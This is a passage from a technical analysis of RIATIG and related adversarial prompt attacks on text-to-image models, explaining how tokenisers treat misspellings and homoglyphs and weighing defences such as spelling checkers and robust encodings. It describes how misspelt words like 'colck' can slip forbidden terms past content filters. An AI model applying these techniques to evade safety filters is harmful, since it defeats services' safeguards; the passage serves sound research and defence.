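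A simple, direct test would be to copy the prompts saved by the search, refine half of the copies, and compare the two sets on perplexity, success rate and human readers' judgments. The other half of the final stage, which tries out prepositions, would have to be turned on or off separately, because a better preposition also lowers perplexity.

It's unclear how often the step ran. The setup instructions for the code Liu and colleagues released list CLIP, DALL·E mini and the Word2vec files, but don't mention GloVe. The released version may omit the vocabulary check or use Word2vec's word list for it.

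One of the published prompts, which describes "a man kite braoding", casts further doubt on the step. "Braoding" is "boarding" with the "o" and the "r" swapped, the same type of error as "parnikg", and by the rule a misspelling with one letter missing should have replaced it. RIATIG can delete any of the six inner letters of "boarding", which gives "barding", "bording", "boading", "boaring", "boardng" and "boardig". Either GloVe contains all six, which is possible but unlikely, or the program never compared them with "braoding".

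## What subword and byte-level tokenisers do instead

A tokeniser whose units are whole words turns every misspelling outside its vocabulary into the same unknown token, as the attacker's second premise assumes. RIATIG's three largest targets almost certainly use tokenisers that split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead, and "paking" and "parnikg" give different pieces. Some of these tokenisers can still produce an unknown token, but only when the prompt contains an unusual character. The misspellings in RIATIG's published prompts contain only ordinary letters and spaces.

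WordPiece, SentencePiece and byte-level pair encoding are three common methods. An invented vocabulary that readers can check by hand is enough to compare them. It contains the 26 letters, numbered 1 to 26, and six longer pieces: "in" (27), "ing" (28), "pa" (29), "king" (30), "par" (31) and "parking" (32). The unknown token is 0. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

### WordPiece takes the longest piece that fits

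BERT, the subword model that a single typo per sentence could badly mislead, uses a WordPiece tokeniser. The tokeniser splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation, then works through each word from left to right, always taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the next letters.

"Parking" is a piece, so it becomes 32. For "paking", the program tries "paking", "pakin", "paki" and "pak" without success, then finds "pa". The rest of the word is "king", which is also a piece, so the result is 29, 30. "Parnikg" begins with "par", but no longer piece matches anything in "nikg", so the program takes those letters one at a time and gets 31, 14, 9, 11, 7. (BERT's real vocabulary, with about 30,000 entries, has separate entries for pieces that continue a word, so the "king" in "paking" isn't the same entry as the word "king".)

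The unknown token appears when no piece matches. This can't happen with English letters, because each has its own entry, but it can happen with a rare character. If someone types "p☂rking", the program matches the "p", finds no entry for the umbrella, and replaces the whole word, including the "p", with a single 0. "B☂s" becomes the same 0, so WordPiece behaves like a word-level system for this narrow class of strings. BERT's program also replaces words of more than 100 or 200 characters, depending on the version, with the unknown token.

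Few image generators use WordPiece. Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, released in 2024, is an exception. It combines a BERT-style encoder with a multilingual variant of T5.

### SentencePiece picks the most probable split

SentencePiece is a Google software library that offers several methods. T5 uses the one called the unigram model, which gives each piece a probability. Among all the ways of cutting a text *x* into pieces, written *S*(*x*), the program chooses the one with the highest product:

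$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S(x)} \prod_i p(s_i)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every single letter has a probability of 0.001, "pa" 0.01, "king" 0.008, "par" 0.006, "ing" 0.02 and "parking" 0.002. For "paking", the split "pa" + "king" scores 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.00008, which is 400 times the 0.0000002 for "pa" + "k" + "ing", so the tokeniser chooses "pa" + "king". For "parnikg", the best split is "par" followed by four single letters. The correct spelling stays whole because its probability of 0.002 is higher than the 0.000048 for "par" + "king".

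The probabilities come from training. The program starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs, estimates how probable each one is in a large body of text, and discards the pieces whose removal matters least. It repeats this until the list shrinks to the size the developers chose, which was 32,000 for T5. It never discards single characters.

A subword tokeniser can only represent the characters in its initial vocabulary. Google built T5's vocabulary from text that was mostly English, with some German, French and Romanian, and it has no entries for Chinese characters or curly brackets, which become the unknown token.

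Unlike WordPiece, SentencePiece keeps the rest of the word when a character is unknown. If the umbrella has no entry in the vocabulary, "p☂rking" becomes "p", unknown, "r", "king", or 16, 0, 18, 30. A snowman in its place would give the same four numbers if it has no entry either. So would an umbrella followed by a snowman, because SentencePiece merges neighbouring unknown characters into one token. These strings are interchangeable because they differ only in their unknown characters. They aren't interchangeable with "b☂s", which has different known letters.

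SentencePiece has an option called byte fallback, which represents a character missing from the vocabulary by its bytes instead of an unknown token. Many later language models use it, but T5 doesn't.

### Byte-level pair encoding joins small pieces

CLIP uses byte-level pair encoding, and so does BART, a Facebook language model whose tokeniser DALL·E mini adapted. In training, the program starts with single bytes, counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and counts again. It later applies the same joins to new text in the same order.

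In the invented vocabulary, the pieces numbered 27 to 32 correspond to six such joins.

| Join | parking | paking | parnikg |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | p a r k i n g | p a k i n g | p a r n i k g |
| i + n | p a r k in g | p a k in g | p a r n i k g |
| in + g | p a r k ing | p a k ing | p a r n i k g |
| p + a | pa r k ing | pa k ing | pa r n i k g |
| k + ing | pa r king | pa king | pa r n i k g |
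| pa + r | par king | pa king | par n i k g |
| par + king | parking | pa king | par n i k g |

"Paking" stops at two pieces because the list has no join for "pa" and "king". In "parnikg", the "i" and the "n" are in the wrong order for the first join, so the pieces that depend on it never form.

Keras' documentation page *byte pair tokenizer* gives a similar example, in which seven joins turn "butterfly" into "butter" and "fly". The same joins would turn the misspelling "buterfly" into "bu", "t", "er" and "fly", and "buttrefly" into "butt", "r", "e" and "fly". Both misspellings keep the token "fly", so the model would still receive part of the original word.

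The pieces depend on how often strings occurred in the training text, so they often look arbitrary. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 127 is a single token, while 677 is two.

Pair encoding can start from characters, but then any character missing from its vocabulary becomes an unknown token, as with T5. In a code comment reproduced in Voxel51's and Cerebras's documentation, the developers explain that they chose bytes because avoiding unknown tokens in a dataset of about 10 billion tokens would take around 5,000 different characters, a large part of a typical vocabulary of 32,000. Starting from bytes takes 256 entries and covers every character. An English letter is one byte and the umbrella is three (226, 152 and 130), so "P☂rking" becomes "p", three bytes, "r" and "king", with no unknown token.

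CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 entries, none of which is an unknown token. The entries are the 256 byte values, the same 256 again for bytes at the end of a word, 48,894 pieces made by joining bytes, and two markers for the start and end of the text.

The table compares the three methods.

| Text | WordPiece | SentencePiece as in T5 | Byte-level pair encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| parking | parking | parking | parking |
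| paking | pa, king | pa, king | pa, king |
| parnikg | par, n, i, k, g | par, n, i, k, g | par, n, i, k, g |
| p☂rking | unknown | p, unknown, r, king | p, 3 bytes, r, king |

The first three rows agree only because the vocabulary is so small. With a realistic vocabulary, the methods often split the same misspelling in different places.

### What is still interchangeable

With a byte-level tokeniser, it's possible to prove that "paking" and "parnikg" aren't interchangeable, whatever the vocabulary. Most tokenisers clean up the text first, for instance by converting it to lower case. Let *N*(*x*) be the cleaned-up text, *T*(*x*) the sequence of numbers as before, and *J* the operation of looking up the pieces and joining them together again. Nothing gets lost between the clean-up and the numbers, so

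$$J(T(x)) = N(x)$$

If two words *w* and *w′* had the same token numbers, joining their pieces would give the same text, so *N*(*w*) = *N*(*w′*). Two words can therefore be interchangeable only if the clean-up makes them identical. The clean-up leaves "paking" and "parnikg" different because both are already lower-case strings of ordinary letters. The same argument works for T5 and BERT as long as no unknown token appears.

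The clean-up creates some small groups of strings that become the same input. The copy of CLIP's tokeniser that Towhee publishes converts text to lower case before splitting it into pieces, so "Parking" and "parking" are the same input. CLIP also separates digits from letters, which makes "bus7" and "bus 7" the same. Each of these groups contains different ways of writing one text, whereas the enormous group in a word-level system contains unrelated strings.

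Each of the 389 single-typo misspellings of "parking" gives CLIP a different input, so its sensitivity is 100% by Pruthi and colleagues' measure, like that of a character-level model.

The encoder could still turn different inputs into similar vectors, and a good one should do that for "paking" and "parnikg", since both are misspellings of "parking". An attacker who swaps one for the other may therefore get nearly the same picture, but the tokeniser doesn't guarantee it.

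### The tokenisers of DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Imagen

Liu and colleagues attacked stand-ins for three large models, so what matters is the stand-ins' tokenisers.

| Target | Stand-in | Tokeniser | Could "paking" and "parnikg" collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | DALL·E mini | Byte-level pair encoding, adapted from BART | No |
| DALL·E 2 | LAION's open version | Very probably CLIP's byte-level pair encoding | No |
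| Imagen | An open reimplementation | Presumably T5's SentencePiece | No, but a rare character could become unknown |

Liu and colleagues' setup instructions for DALL·E mini call for min-dalle, which kuprel's *min(DALL·E)* describes as a version of the model stripped down for generating images. PaddlePaddle's *Source code for paddlenlp.transformers.dallebart.tokenizer* (2022), written for another version, describes the tokeniser as byte-level pair encoding. It also lists an unknown token, but this doesn't establish the attacker's argument, because a tokeniser can list a token that no text ever produces. If every byte has its own number, the tokeniser can encode any text without using the unknown token.

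PaddlePaddle's version cleans up the text more thoroughly than CLIP does. It converts foreign and accented letters to the nearest plain ones, so "parking" with a Cyrillic "а" becomes ordinary "parking". It replaces emojis with their names. It also reduces any letter repeated four or more times in a row to one, so "parkiiiing" becomes "parking". Both misspellings are then tokenised as the correct word, whereas a word-level system would turn them into an unknown token. Kuprel's version may leave out some of these steps, but none of them would change "paking" or "parnikg".

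The tokeniser in the DALL·E 2 stand-in is less certain. LAION (2022) published the stand-in as a pretrained version of DALL·E 2, and the original DALL·E 2 uses CLIP to encode the prompt. LAION's *A Text-Conditioned Diffusion-Prior* describes a component for open versions of DALL·E 2 that also works with CLIP. The prompts used to attack OpenAI's own service would have passed through the same kind of tokeniser.

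Google's Imagen uses a frozen T5 encoder, so a reimplementation called Imagen probably does too. T5 can map text to an unknown token, but RIATIG's operations would rarely cause this. Swapping letters, deleting one, inserting a space or writing "0" for "o" all leave characters that are in T5's vocabulary.

The words "paking" and "parnikg" therefore couldn't have collapsed this way on any of the three black-box targets. This is a problem for the check against GloVe, which Liu and colleagues needed only for these targets, because every replacement that passed it changed the model's input.

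The high success rates are consistent with this, because a small change to the input often leaves the image much the same, and the refinement may have changed few prompts.

### A flying "colck"

Liu and colleagues' published examples for the three large models include the prompt "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe". They evidently meant it to produce a picture of a clock flying in a blue sky.

If the model turned "colck" into an unknown token, the prompt would amount to "a [unknown] is flying in the blue phoebe". A phoebe is a small American bird, so the images would probably show a bird, perhaps a blue one, and rarely a clock. If the prompt does produce a clock, which is presumably why the researchers chose it as an example, "colck" must have kept some of the meaning of "clock".

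This could happen in at least two ways. The pieces of "colck" may overlap with those of "clock", or the encoder may have learned the typo itself. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million pictures with text from the web, which must include many pictures of clocks with misspelt captions.

The example is only suggestive, because RIATIG's search keeps whatever works and some other feature of the prompt could have produced the clock. Liu and colleagues don't report a simple control, which would be to replace "colck" with "parnikg" and generate the picture again from the same noise. If both misspellings were unknown, the two pictures would be identical. If the clock disappeared, its meaning must have come from the letters of "colck".

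Other published prompts support the same conclusion. "A tran is passing through a villa ge" seems to describe a train passing through a village, and "a hoesse is standing on gra ss" seems to describe a horse on grass. In a word-level system, "tran" and "hoesse" would be no more useful for drawing a train or a horse than any other gibberish, so a search for effective prompts would not favour them.

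### Made-up words that mean something

Macaronic prompting, one of the rival attacks in RIATIG's comparison, deliberately uses words that no vocabulary contains. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, built them by combining parts of words from several languages. For example, "uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the words for "birds" in Italian ("uccelli"), French ("oiseaux"), German ("Vögel") and Spanish ("pájaros"). DALL·E 2 generated pictures of birds from it.

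DALL·E 2 drew butterflies for two made-up words, "farpapmaripterling" and "maripofarterling". DALL·E mini drew butterflies for the second but mushrooms for the first. DALL·E mini clearly didn't turn both words into an unknown token, because it would then have drawn the same kind of thing for each.

Millière suspects that subword pieces partly explain why the gibberish "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL·E 2 draw birds, as an earlier team had found. CLIP's tokeniser splits the phrase into pieces, and some of the first ones also occur at the start of "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families.

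The pieces can explain only part of why invented words work. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" cut the four bird words in places that don't match the tokeniser's cuts, and they worked just as well on DALL·E 2. Other invented words contain no meaningful part of any real word. "Vacyloraxin" only sounds like a medicine, but DALL·E 2 drew medicines for it, and "Woldenbüchel" produced German or Austrian villages. On DALL·E mini, "voiscellpajaraux" produced houses instead of birds, which Millière thinks may be because both the word and the houses look French. The model seems to respond both to recognisable parts and to the general look of a word, and it's hard to predict which will have more effect.

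Millière gives sample pictures but no success rates or control group. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, though, the method usually worked on DALL·E mini and DALL·E 2 and never on the three GANs. This fits the idea that only the large models use the pieces of a made-up word.

### Letters that look the same

A word such as "vacyloraxin" consists of ordinary letters, but unknown tokens are most likely when a prompt contains lookalike characters from other alphabets. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced single letters with such characters in prompts for DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a round Korean letter, the actresses in the pictures looked Korean. When they replaced the "A" of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek capital alpha,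 which looks identical, DALL·E 2 drew Greek cities.

A tokeniser that turned every foreign letter into an unknown token couldn't produce such specific effects, because the encoder would receive the same number for the Korean letter and the Greek one. In a byte-level system they remain distinct, and related letters share bytes. The lowercase Greek letters all begin with byte 206 or 207, and the Russian ones with 208 or 209. This may make it easier for the encoder to learn which alphabet a letter belongs to, although frequent letters also get their own vocabulary entries.

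For a larger test on Stable Diffusion, Struppek and colleagues wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other topics such as food and clothing. They added one foreign character between the words and generated 100 pictures for every combination of prompt and character, using the same noise with and without the character. The Greek letter mostly changed buildings, while the Korean one strongly affected people's appearance. The Cyrillic letter had less effect overall.

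They then tested whether the text encoder is responsible by measuring how many standard deviations closer an alphabet's characters are to words for the matching culture than Latin letters are.

| Alphabet | CLIP, as used in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A multilingual version of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

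All five effects are statistically significant in CLIP, but none is in the multilingual version. In another experiment, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and shifted its text vectors by the difference between a Latin letter and a foreign one. The pictures changed in much the same way, which is good evidence that the effect comes from the encoder.

A character's effect also depends on the model. "Ọ", an "o" with a dot below, occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages. It made DALL·E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

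In these models, it matters which character an attacker substitutes. A reader may not notice a Greek "ο" in place of a Latin one, but it can change which country the picture shows. AttnGAN deletes both the Greek letter and the Korean one before it looks up the word, so swapping one for the other has no effect there.

### Typos that people really make

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the DeepWordBug team) studied more ordinary mistakes in Stable Diffusion prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*. They used typos such as "rde" for "red", lookalikes such as "0n" for "on", and similar-sounding replacements such as "read" for "red".

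The attack is untargeted, so any large change in the picture counts as success. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the pictures most. Then, starting with the most important word, it makes five random alterations of each word and keeps the one that changes the pictures most. It compares sets of pictures rather than single ones because the noise alone makes two pictures from the same prompt differ.

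The researchers ran the attack on 100 prompts from each of four collections. They used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to the original text, and multiplied the similarity by 100. Three people also rated how well the pictures fitted the text, and an attack counted as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. The table gives the results for typos with one of the two best versions of the attack.

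| Source of the prompts | Average edit distance | CLIP score before and after | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.92 | 27.61 → 23.21 | 84% |
| DiffusionDB, prompts by users | 2.29 | 29.17 → 22.70 | 77% |
| LAION-COCO, machine-written captions | 2.08 | 27.54 → 21.73 | 80% |
| SBU, captions from the web | 2.97 | 24.99 → 19.65 | 84% |

Two or three edits to a prompt of about ten words usually spoiled the picture. Across all kinds of edit, people judged 76% to 86% of these attacks successful. The other version of the attack made fewer edits and succeeded 70% to 84% of the time. The human ratings exclude prompts whose altered text produced a clearly better picture than the original, so the success rates are slightly too high.

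The success rates alone can't show that the letters mattered. A misspelling that only erased "ball" from "a red ball on green grass" would also spoil the picture, and the experiment didn't test prompts with the important words removed.

A comparison with random edits gives stronger evidence that the choice of letters matters. On the captions from the web, Gao and colleagues found that random edits did less damage than chosen ones even when every word in the prompt was altered. In that case the two kinds of edit can differ only in their letters, which would make no difference if all misspellings became one unknown token.

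However, some of the permitted edits don't change CLIP's input, because its tokeniser converts everything to lower case. These include changing a letter's case, which is one of the permitted typos, and replacing "sky" with "SKY", one example of a similar-sounding replacement. Random edits would sometimes include these, while the search would nearly always avoid them because it has five versions to choose from. This explains some of the gap between random and chosen edits, and it would also do so in a word-level system.

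The same problem affects their finding that lookalikes reduced the match fastest, ordinary typos more slowly, and similar-sounding replacements most slowly. This order fits a model that processes the letters, but it may partly come from edits that did nothing. The problem also inflates the edit distances for similar-sounding replacements, which average 5.0 to 5.9 with this version of the attack, because changing "sky" to "SKY" counts as three edits but has no effect.

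CharGrad's results on Stable Diffusion are probably stronger evidence against a collapse. A method that chose the least noticeable changes had to alter most of a word's letters before the picture changed enough. Together with Millière's mushroom and butterfly examples, these results leave little doubt that models with these tokenisers respond to how a word is misspelt.

### Text encoders in current image models

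All these experiments used models from 2021 to 2023. Later open models have moved towards larger text encoders, and their developers publish which ones they use.

| Model | Text encoder | Can text reach an unknown token? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Yes, in T5, through characters missing from its list |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | A vision-language model from Mistral | No |
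| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | No |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 (2025) | A vision-language model and ByT5 | No |

The language models from Mistral and Qwen have byte-level tokenisers. ByT5 goes further and gives every byte its own token. Tencent added ByT5 to HunyuanImage 2.1 to help the model draw words inside pictures, where the exact letters matter. HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) has no separate text encoder, because a single language model reads the prompt and produces the picture. Its tokeniser is also byte-level.

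Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the only one of these models with an unknown token that a user could reach, and even there the collapse is incomplete. Suppose an attacker replaces the umbrella in "p☂rking" with a snowman. If T5's vocabulary has neither character, T5 receives the same token IDs both times. But the two CLIP encoders receive different bytes, so the image generator's input still changes. The collapse would be complete only if every encoder lost the same information, as happens with rare characters in an Imagen-style model, whose only encoder is T5.

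None of these models produces an unknown token for text typed only in English letters. "Paking" and "parnikg" will be different inputs, though a large language model was trained on so many typos that it may well treat both as "parking".

OpenAI, Google and Midjourney haven't published full descriptions of how their current closed image systems encode a prompt, but what they have released about related models makes an unknown token unlikely. OpenAI's public tokenisers for its language models are byte-level. Google has stated that its open Gemma 3 models use the same tokeniser as Gemini 2.0, and that tokeniser falls back to bytes. An image service could still use another encoder for the picture itself.

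Some services also have a language model rewrite the prompt first, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. If that model corrects "paking" to "parking", the image generator's tokeniser never receives the misspelling. An attacker who submits both misspellings and gets similar pictures can't tell whether the tokeniser discarded the letters, the encoder recognised both words, or another model corrected them first.

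## Defences and what they cost

Developers can correct the prompt before the tokeniser runs, change which strings get the same number, or retrain the text encoder. An ideal defence would turn "paking" back into "parking" and leave every other word alone, but the defences that handle the most misspellings tend to do the most damage to correctly spelled words.

### Checking the prompt's spelling

Liu and colleagues suggest a filter that removes stray spaces and wrong words from prompts. They ran their adversarial prompts through Grammarly, a commercial spelling and grammar checker, and 20% passed. They don't say how many they tested. The 95% confidence interval would be 3% to 56% for ten prompts, or 11% to 32% for all 60 from their main experiments.

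Liu and colleagues quote only one prompt that passes the spelling checker, "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", in which every word is spelt correctly. They attribute this to the tool not inspecting the meaning of the sentence, but inspecting it probably wouldn't have helped. People often ask image generators for things that don't belong together, and the paper's own example of an ordinary prompt is a bowl of soup that doubles as a portal to another dimension. The fruit stand prompt is suspicious only because of the picture it produces, which a text filter doesn't check.

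The 20% also comes from an attack that was not designed to get past Grammarly. An attacker who expected a spelling checker could restrict the search to real words. This would probably weaken the attack only slightly, since RIATIG's success seems to come mostly from its replacement words.

A service then has to decide what to do with the prompts the checker flags. If it rejects them, it turns away everyone who types "tran" for "train" by accident. If it corrects them, the result depends on whether the content filter runs before or after the correction. Suppose a service forbids pictures of clocks by blocking any prompt containing "clock". If the corrector runs first, it turns "colck" into "clock", and the filter blocks the prompt. If the corrector runs after the filter, it makes things worse, because "colck" passes the filter and the image generator then receives the correct word. Liu and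 colleagues report only whether Grammarly flagged each prompt, not what the models drew from the corrected versions.

Correction can also spoil prompts in which the misspelling is deliberate. Someone who asks for a shop sign that reads "Kwik Parking" wants those letters. A language model that rewrites prompts can use more context than a spelling checker, so it might keep "Kwik" and still fix "a red bus paking in a lot". But it can also change words the user chose carefully, and it raises the same problem of where to put the content filter.

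### Recognising the intended word

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser to protect text classifiers from misspellings. It is a small recurrent network that reads a whole sentence and predicts the correct form of each word. It represents a word by its first character, its last character and a count of each character in between. With 66 possible characters, this takes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers.

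The recogniser encodes "parking" as a first "p", a last "g", and one each of "a", "i", "k", "n" and "r". It encodes "parnikg" the same way, so it can't distinguish the misspelling from the correct word. "Paking" is harder because the "r" is missing, and the recogniser has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between "parking", "packing" and other possible words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews in which they had misspelt the words at random. Its vocabulary is 10,000 words, so it has an unknown token too. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in training, and the recogniser can't reproduce them even when they are spelt correctly. The researchers tried three ways of handling a word the recogniser labels unknown: passing it on as typed, giving it to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews with 78,000 different words,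 and replacing it with the neutral word "a".

The table shows how each choice affected BERT, the subword model, when it classified reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could swap, delete, insert or substitute letters, but could not change the first or last letter of a word.

| Unrecognised words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
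|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No recogniser) | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask the larger recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The larger recogniser gets the most words right, yet replacing unrecognised words with "a" protects the classifier slightly better. The gap is only two points after one edit and half a point after two, but word-level and character-level classifiers showed the same pattern under one edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain it by sensitivity, the share of misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs. In full, it is

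$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\{V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\}}{n}\right]$$

where *s′*<sub>1</sub> to *s′<sub>n</sub>* are the misspelt versions of a sentence *s*, *W* is the recogniser, *V* converts its output into the classifier's input, and # counts the different results.

Suppose the recogniser turns 300 of the 389 single-typo misspellings of "parking" into "parking" and 40 into "packing", and fails to recognise the other 49. If it passes those 49 on as typed, BERT can receive 51 different inputs, a sensitivity of 13%. If it replaces them with "a", BERT can receive only three, a sensitivity of less than 1%. The recogniser makes the same number of mistakes either way, but the second method leaves the attacker far fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

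Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word does more harm to correct text. In a test where a classifier judged whether the two sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing, its accuracy without any attack fell from 89% to 84%, or ten more errors. Pruthi and colleagues found that the recogniser had changed correctly spelt names. Passing unrecognised words on as typed did not lower accuracy on the same test.

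Later researchers found attacks that the recogniser doesn't stop. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) showed that the recogniser and a standard spelling checker both do poorly on lookalike characters, spellings that only sound right, and words run together. Their alternative weighs how close each candidate is in spelling against BERT's estimate of how well it fits the sentence, and it did about as well as crowd workers. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) presents an attack called Charmer, which succeeded every time against a BERT model protected by the recogniser once the attack was allowed to change first and last letters. That isn't surprising, because those two letters each make up a third of the recogniser's input. RIATIG's inserted spaces would also cause the recogniser trouble, because it would receive "fiel d" as two words.

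### When an unknown token helps the defender

Replacing unrecognised words with "a" turns many misspellings into the same input. A word-level vocabulary also does this, though not by design, which is why Pruthi and colleagues found the word-level model harder to fool than the character-level and subword models.

They count a classifier as robust on a sentence only if its answer is right for every misspelling that the attacker may use:

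$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{s'} \mathbf{1}\big[C(s') = y\big]\right]$$

Here *C*(*s′*) is the classifier's answer for the misspelt sentence *s′*, *y* is the right answer, and **1** is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A single misclassified input brings the minimum down to 0, so the number of different inputs matters a great deal.

If each distinct input independently had a 1% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of the 21 distinct inputs a word-level model received in the "parking" example would work is 1 − 0.99<sup>21</sup>, or about 19%. With a character-level model's 389, it is about 98%. Real inputs aren't independent, and an unknown token that erases the key word of a sentence surely has more than a 1% chance of changing the answer, but the character-level model is still easier to attack. Without any defence, a single edit cut the accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues'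 word-level classifier from 79.2% to 58.6% and that of their character-level one from 70.3% to 32.6%.

A classifier can often label a text correctly without the misspelt word. If "dreadful" turns into "a", "cold" may still be enough to show that a review is negative. But if an image generator loses the word "bus" from "a red bus in a lot", it loses the bus too, because nothing else in the prompt identifies the vehicle. Collapsing a misspelt word into "a" doesn't restore the original word, so it's a poor defence against an attacker who only wants to spoil the picture.

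A word-level vocabulary is much better against an attacker who uses misspellings to get a forbidden word past a filter. If a service blocks "clock" and its image model has a byte-level tokeniser, "colck" passes the filter and the encoder may still encode it as a clock. If the model instead has a word-level vocabulary without "colck", the misspelling still passes the filter but contributes nothing that could produce a clock, so the attacker gains nothing. The freedom to choose the tidiest misspelling is a small advantage by comparison, since it only affects how the prompt looks.

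This protection covers only misspellings. RIATIG could still build its prompts from real words in the vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues' success against AttnGAN shows that it did. Ordinary users would also lose every word they mistype, which is a serious drawback. The developers of current image models have taken the opposite approach, for reasons unrelated to security.

### Giving a word and its typos one code

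An unknown token merges the misspellings of "parking" with each other but not with "parking". *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposes merging them with the correct word too, by replacing each word with a code before the model reads the text. The aim is to give a word and all its typos the same code. If this works for every word in a sentence, no permitted typo can affect the model.

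Some typos could come from either of two words. "Paking" is "parking" without the "r" and "packing" without the "c". If the two words have different codes, "paking" can match only one of them, so the other word has a typo that changes its code. An attacker can also turn "parking" directly into "packing" by changing one letter. The only way to prevent both problems is to give "parking" and "packing" the same code.

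Jones and colleagues describe the trade-off with two quantities. Stability measures how few codes the typos of a word can lead to:

$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,\lvert B(w)\rvert$$

where *ρ*(*w*) is the frequency of the word *w* and *B*(*w*) is the set of codes that *w* and its permitted typos can get. The best possible value is −1, when every word leads to exactly one code. Fidelity measures how well the codes keep different words apart:

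$$\mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2$$

Each word has a vector *v<sub>w</sub>* with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and *μ<sub>c(w)</sub>* is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors of all words that share its code. Fidelity is 0 if every word has its own code and falls most when two common words share a code.

If a vocabulary contains only "parking", "packing" and "bus", with frequencies of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the typo "paking" could come from either "parking" or "packing". A typo that could come from two words gets the code of the more frequent one, which here is "parking".

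| | Separate codes | "Parking" and "packing" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codes reachable from "parking" | 2 | 1 |
| Codes reachable from "packing" | 2 | 1 |
| Codes reachable from "bus" | 1 | 1 |
| Stability | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability | −1.19 | −0.75 |

With separate codes, the stability is −(0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = −1.7. Merging two words with frequencies *p* and *q* lowers fidelity by 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which here is 0.12/0.7, or about 0.17. The last row combines stability and fidelity using Jones and colleagues' weights. The merged version scores higher, so the program would merge the words. It would keep them apart only if the weight on fidelity were more than about 0.8.

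Merged words take the spelling of the most frequent one. This corrects "a red bus paking in a lot" to "a red bus parking in a lot", but it also wrongly changes "a woman packing a suitcase" to "a woman parking a suitcase".

The program doesn't match "parnikg" to "parking", because the version for ordinary typos allows only one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of neighbouring letters per word, and "parnikg" needs more than one. Strings that aren't a typo of any known word get a shared code for unknown words, so even this defence has an unknown token. Jones and colleagues also built a version for attackers who rearrange a word's inner letters in any order, and that version would match the two words.

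Jones and colleagues grouped 100,000 common words in this way and tested the result on six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The figures are averages, and the attacker could put a typo into every word.

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

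The 71.3% accuracy is guaranteed against all permitted misspellings. "The movie was miserable" has more than 430 million of them, too many to try, but for most sentences, the original and all its misspellings produce fewer than nine different encodings, and a program can check each one. Jones and colleagues could only run a limited search on the other two systems, so a more thorough attacker would probably reduce those systems' accuracy further.

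In exchange, BERT loses ten points on correct text. It loses more than fifteen on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, presumably because a single word often decides the answer there. An image prompt is closer to that task than to a film review, since changing one word can change what the picture should show. "Bear" and "beer", for example, differ by one inner letter. Jones and colleagues didn't try their encodings on an image generator, but it's hard to see how a model could draw the right thing from text in which such pairs have become the same word.

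The guarantee also covers only the typos that the encodings were built for. As with the word recogniser, the first and last letters have to stay the same. Without the limits on typos, Charmer defeated robust encodings every time.

### Training CLIP to tolerate changed letters

The remaining option is adversarial training, which trains the encoder on misspelt text and leaves the prompt and tokeniser unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest it as a defence against RIATIG, but point out that the training data for modern image models is enormous. Imagen's, for example, has about 460 million image-text pairs.

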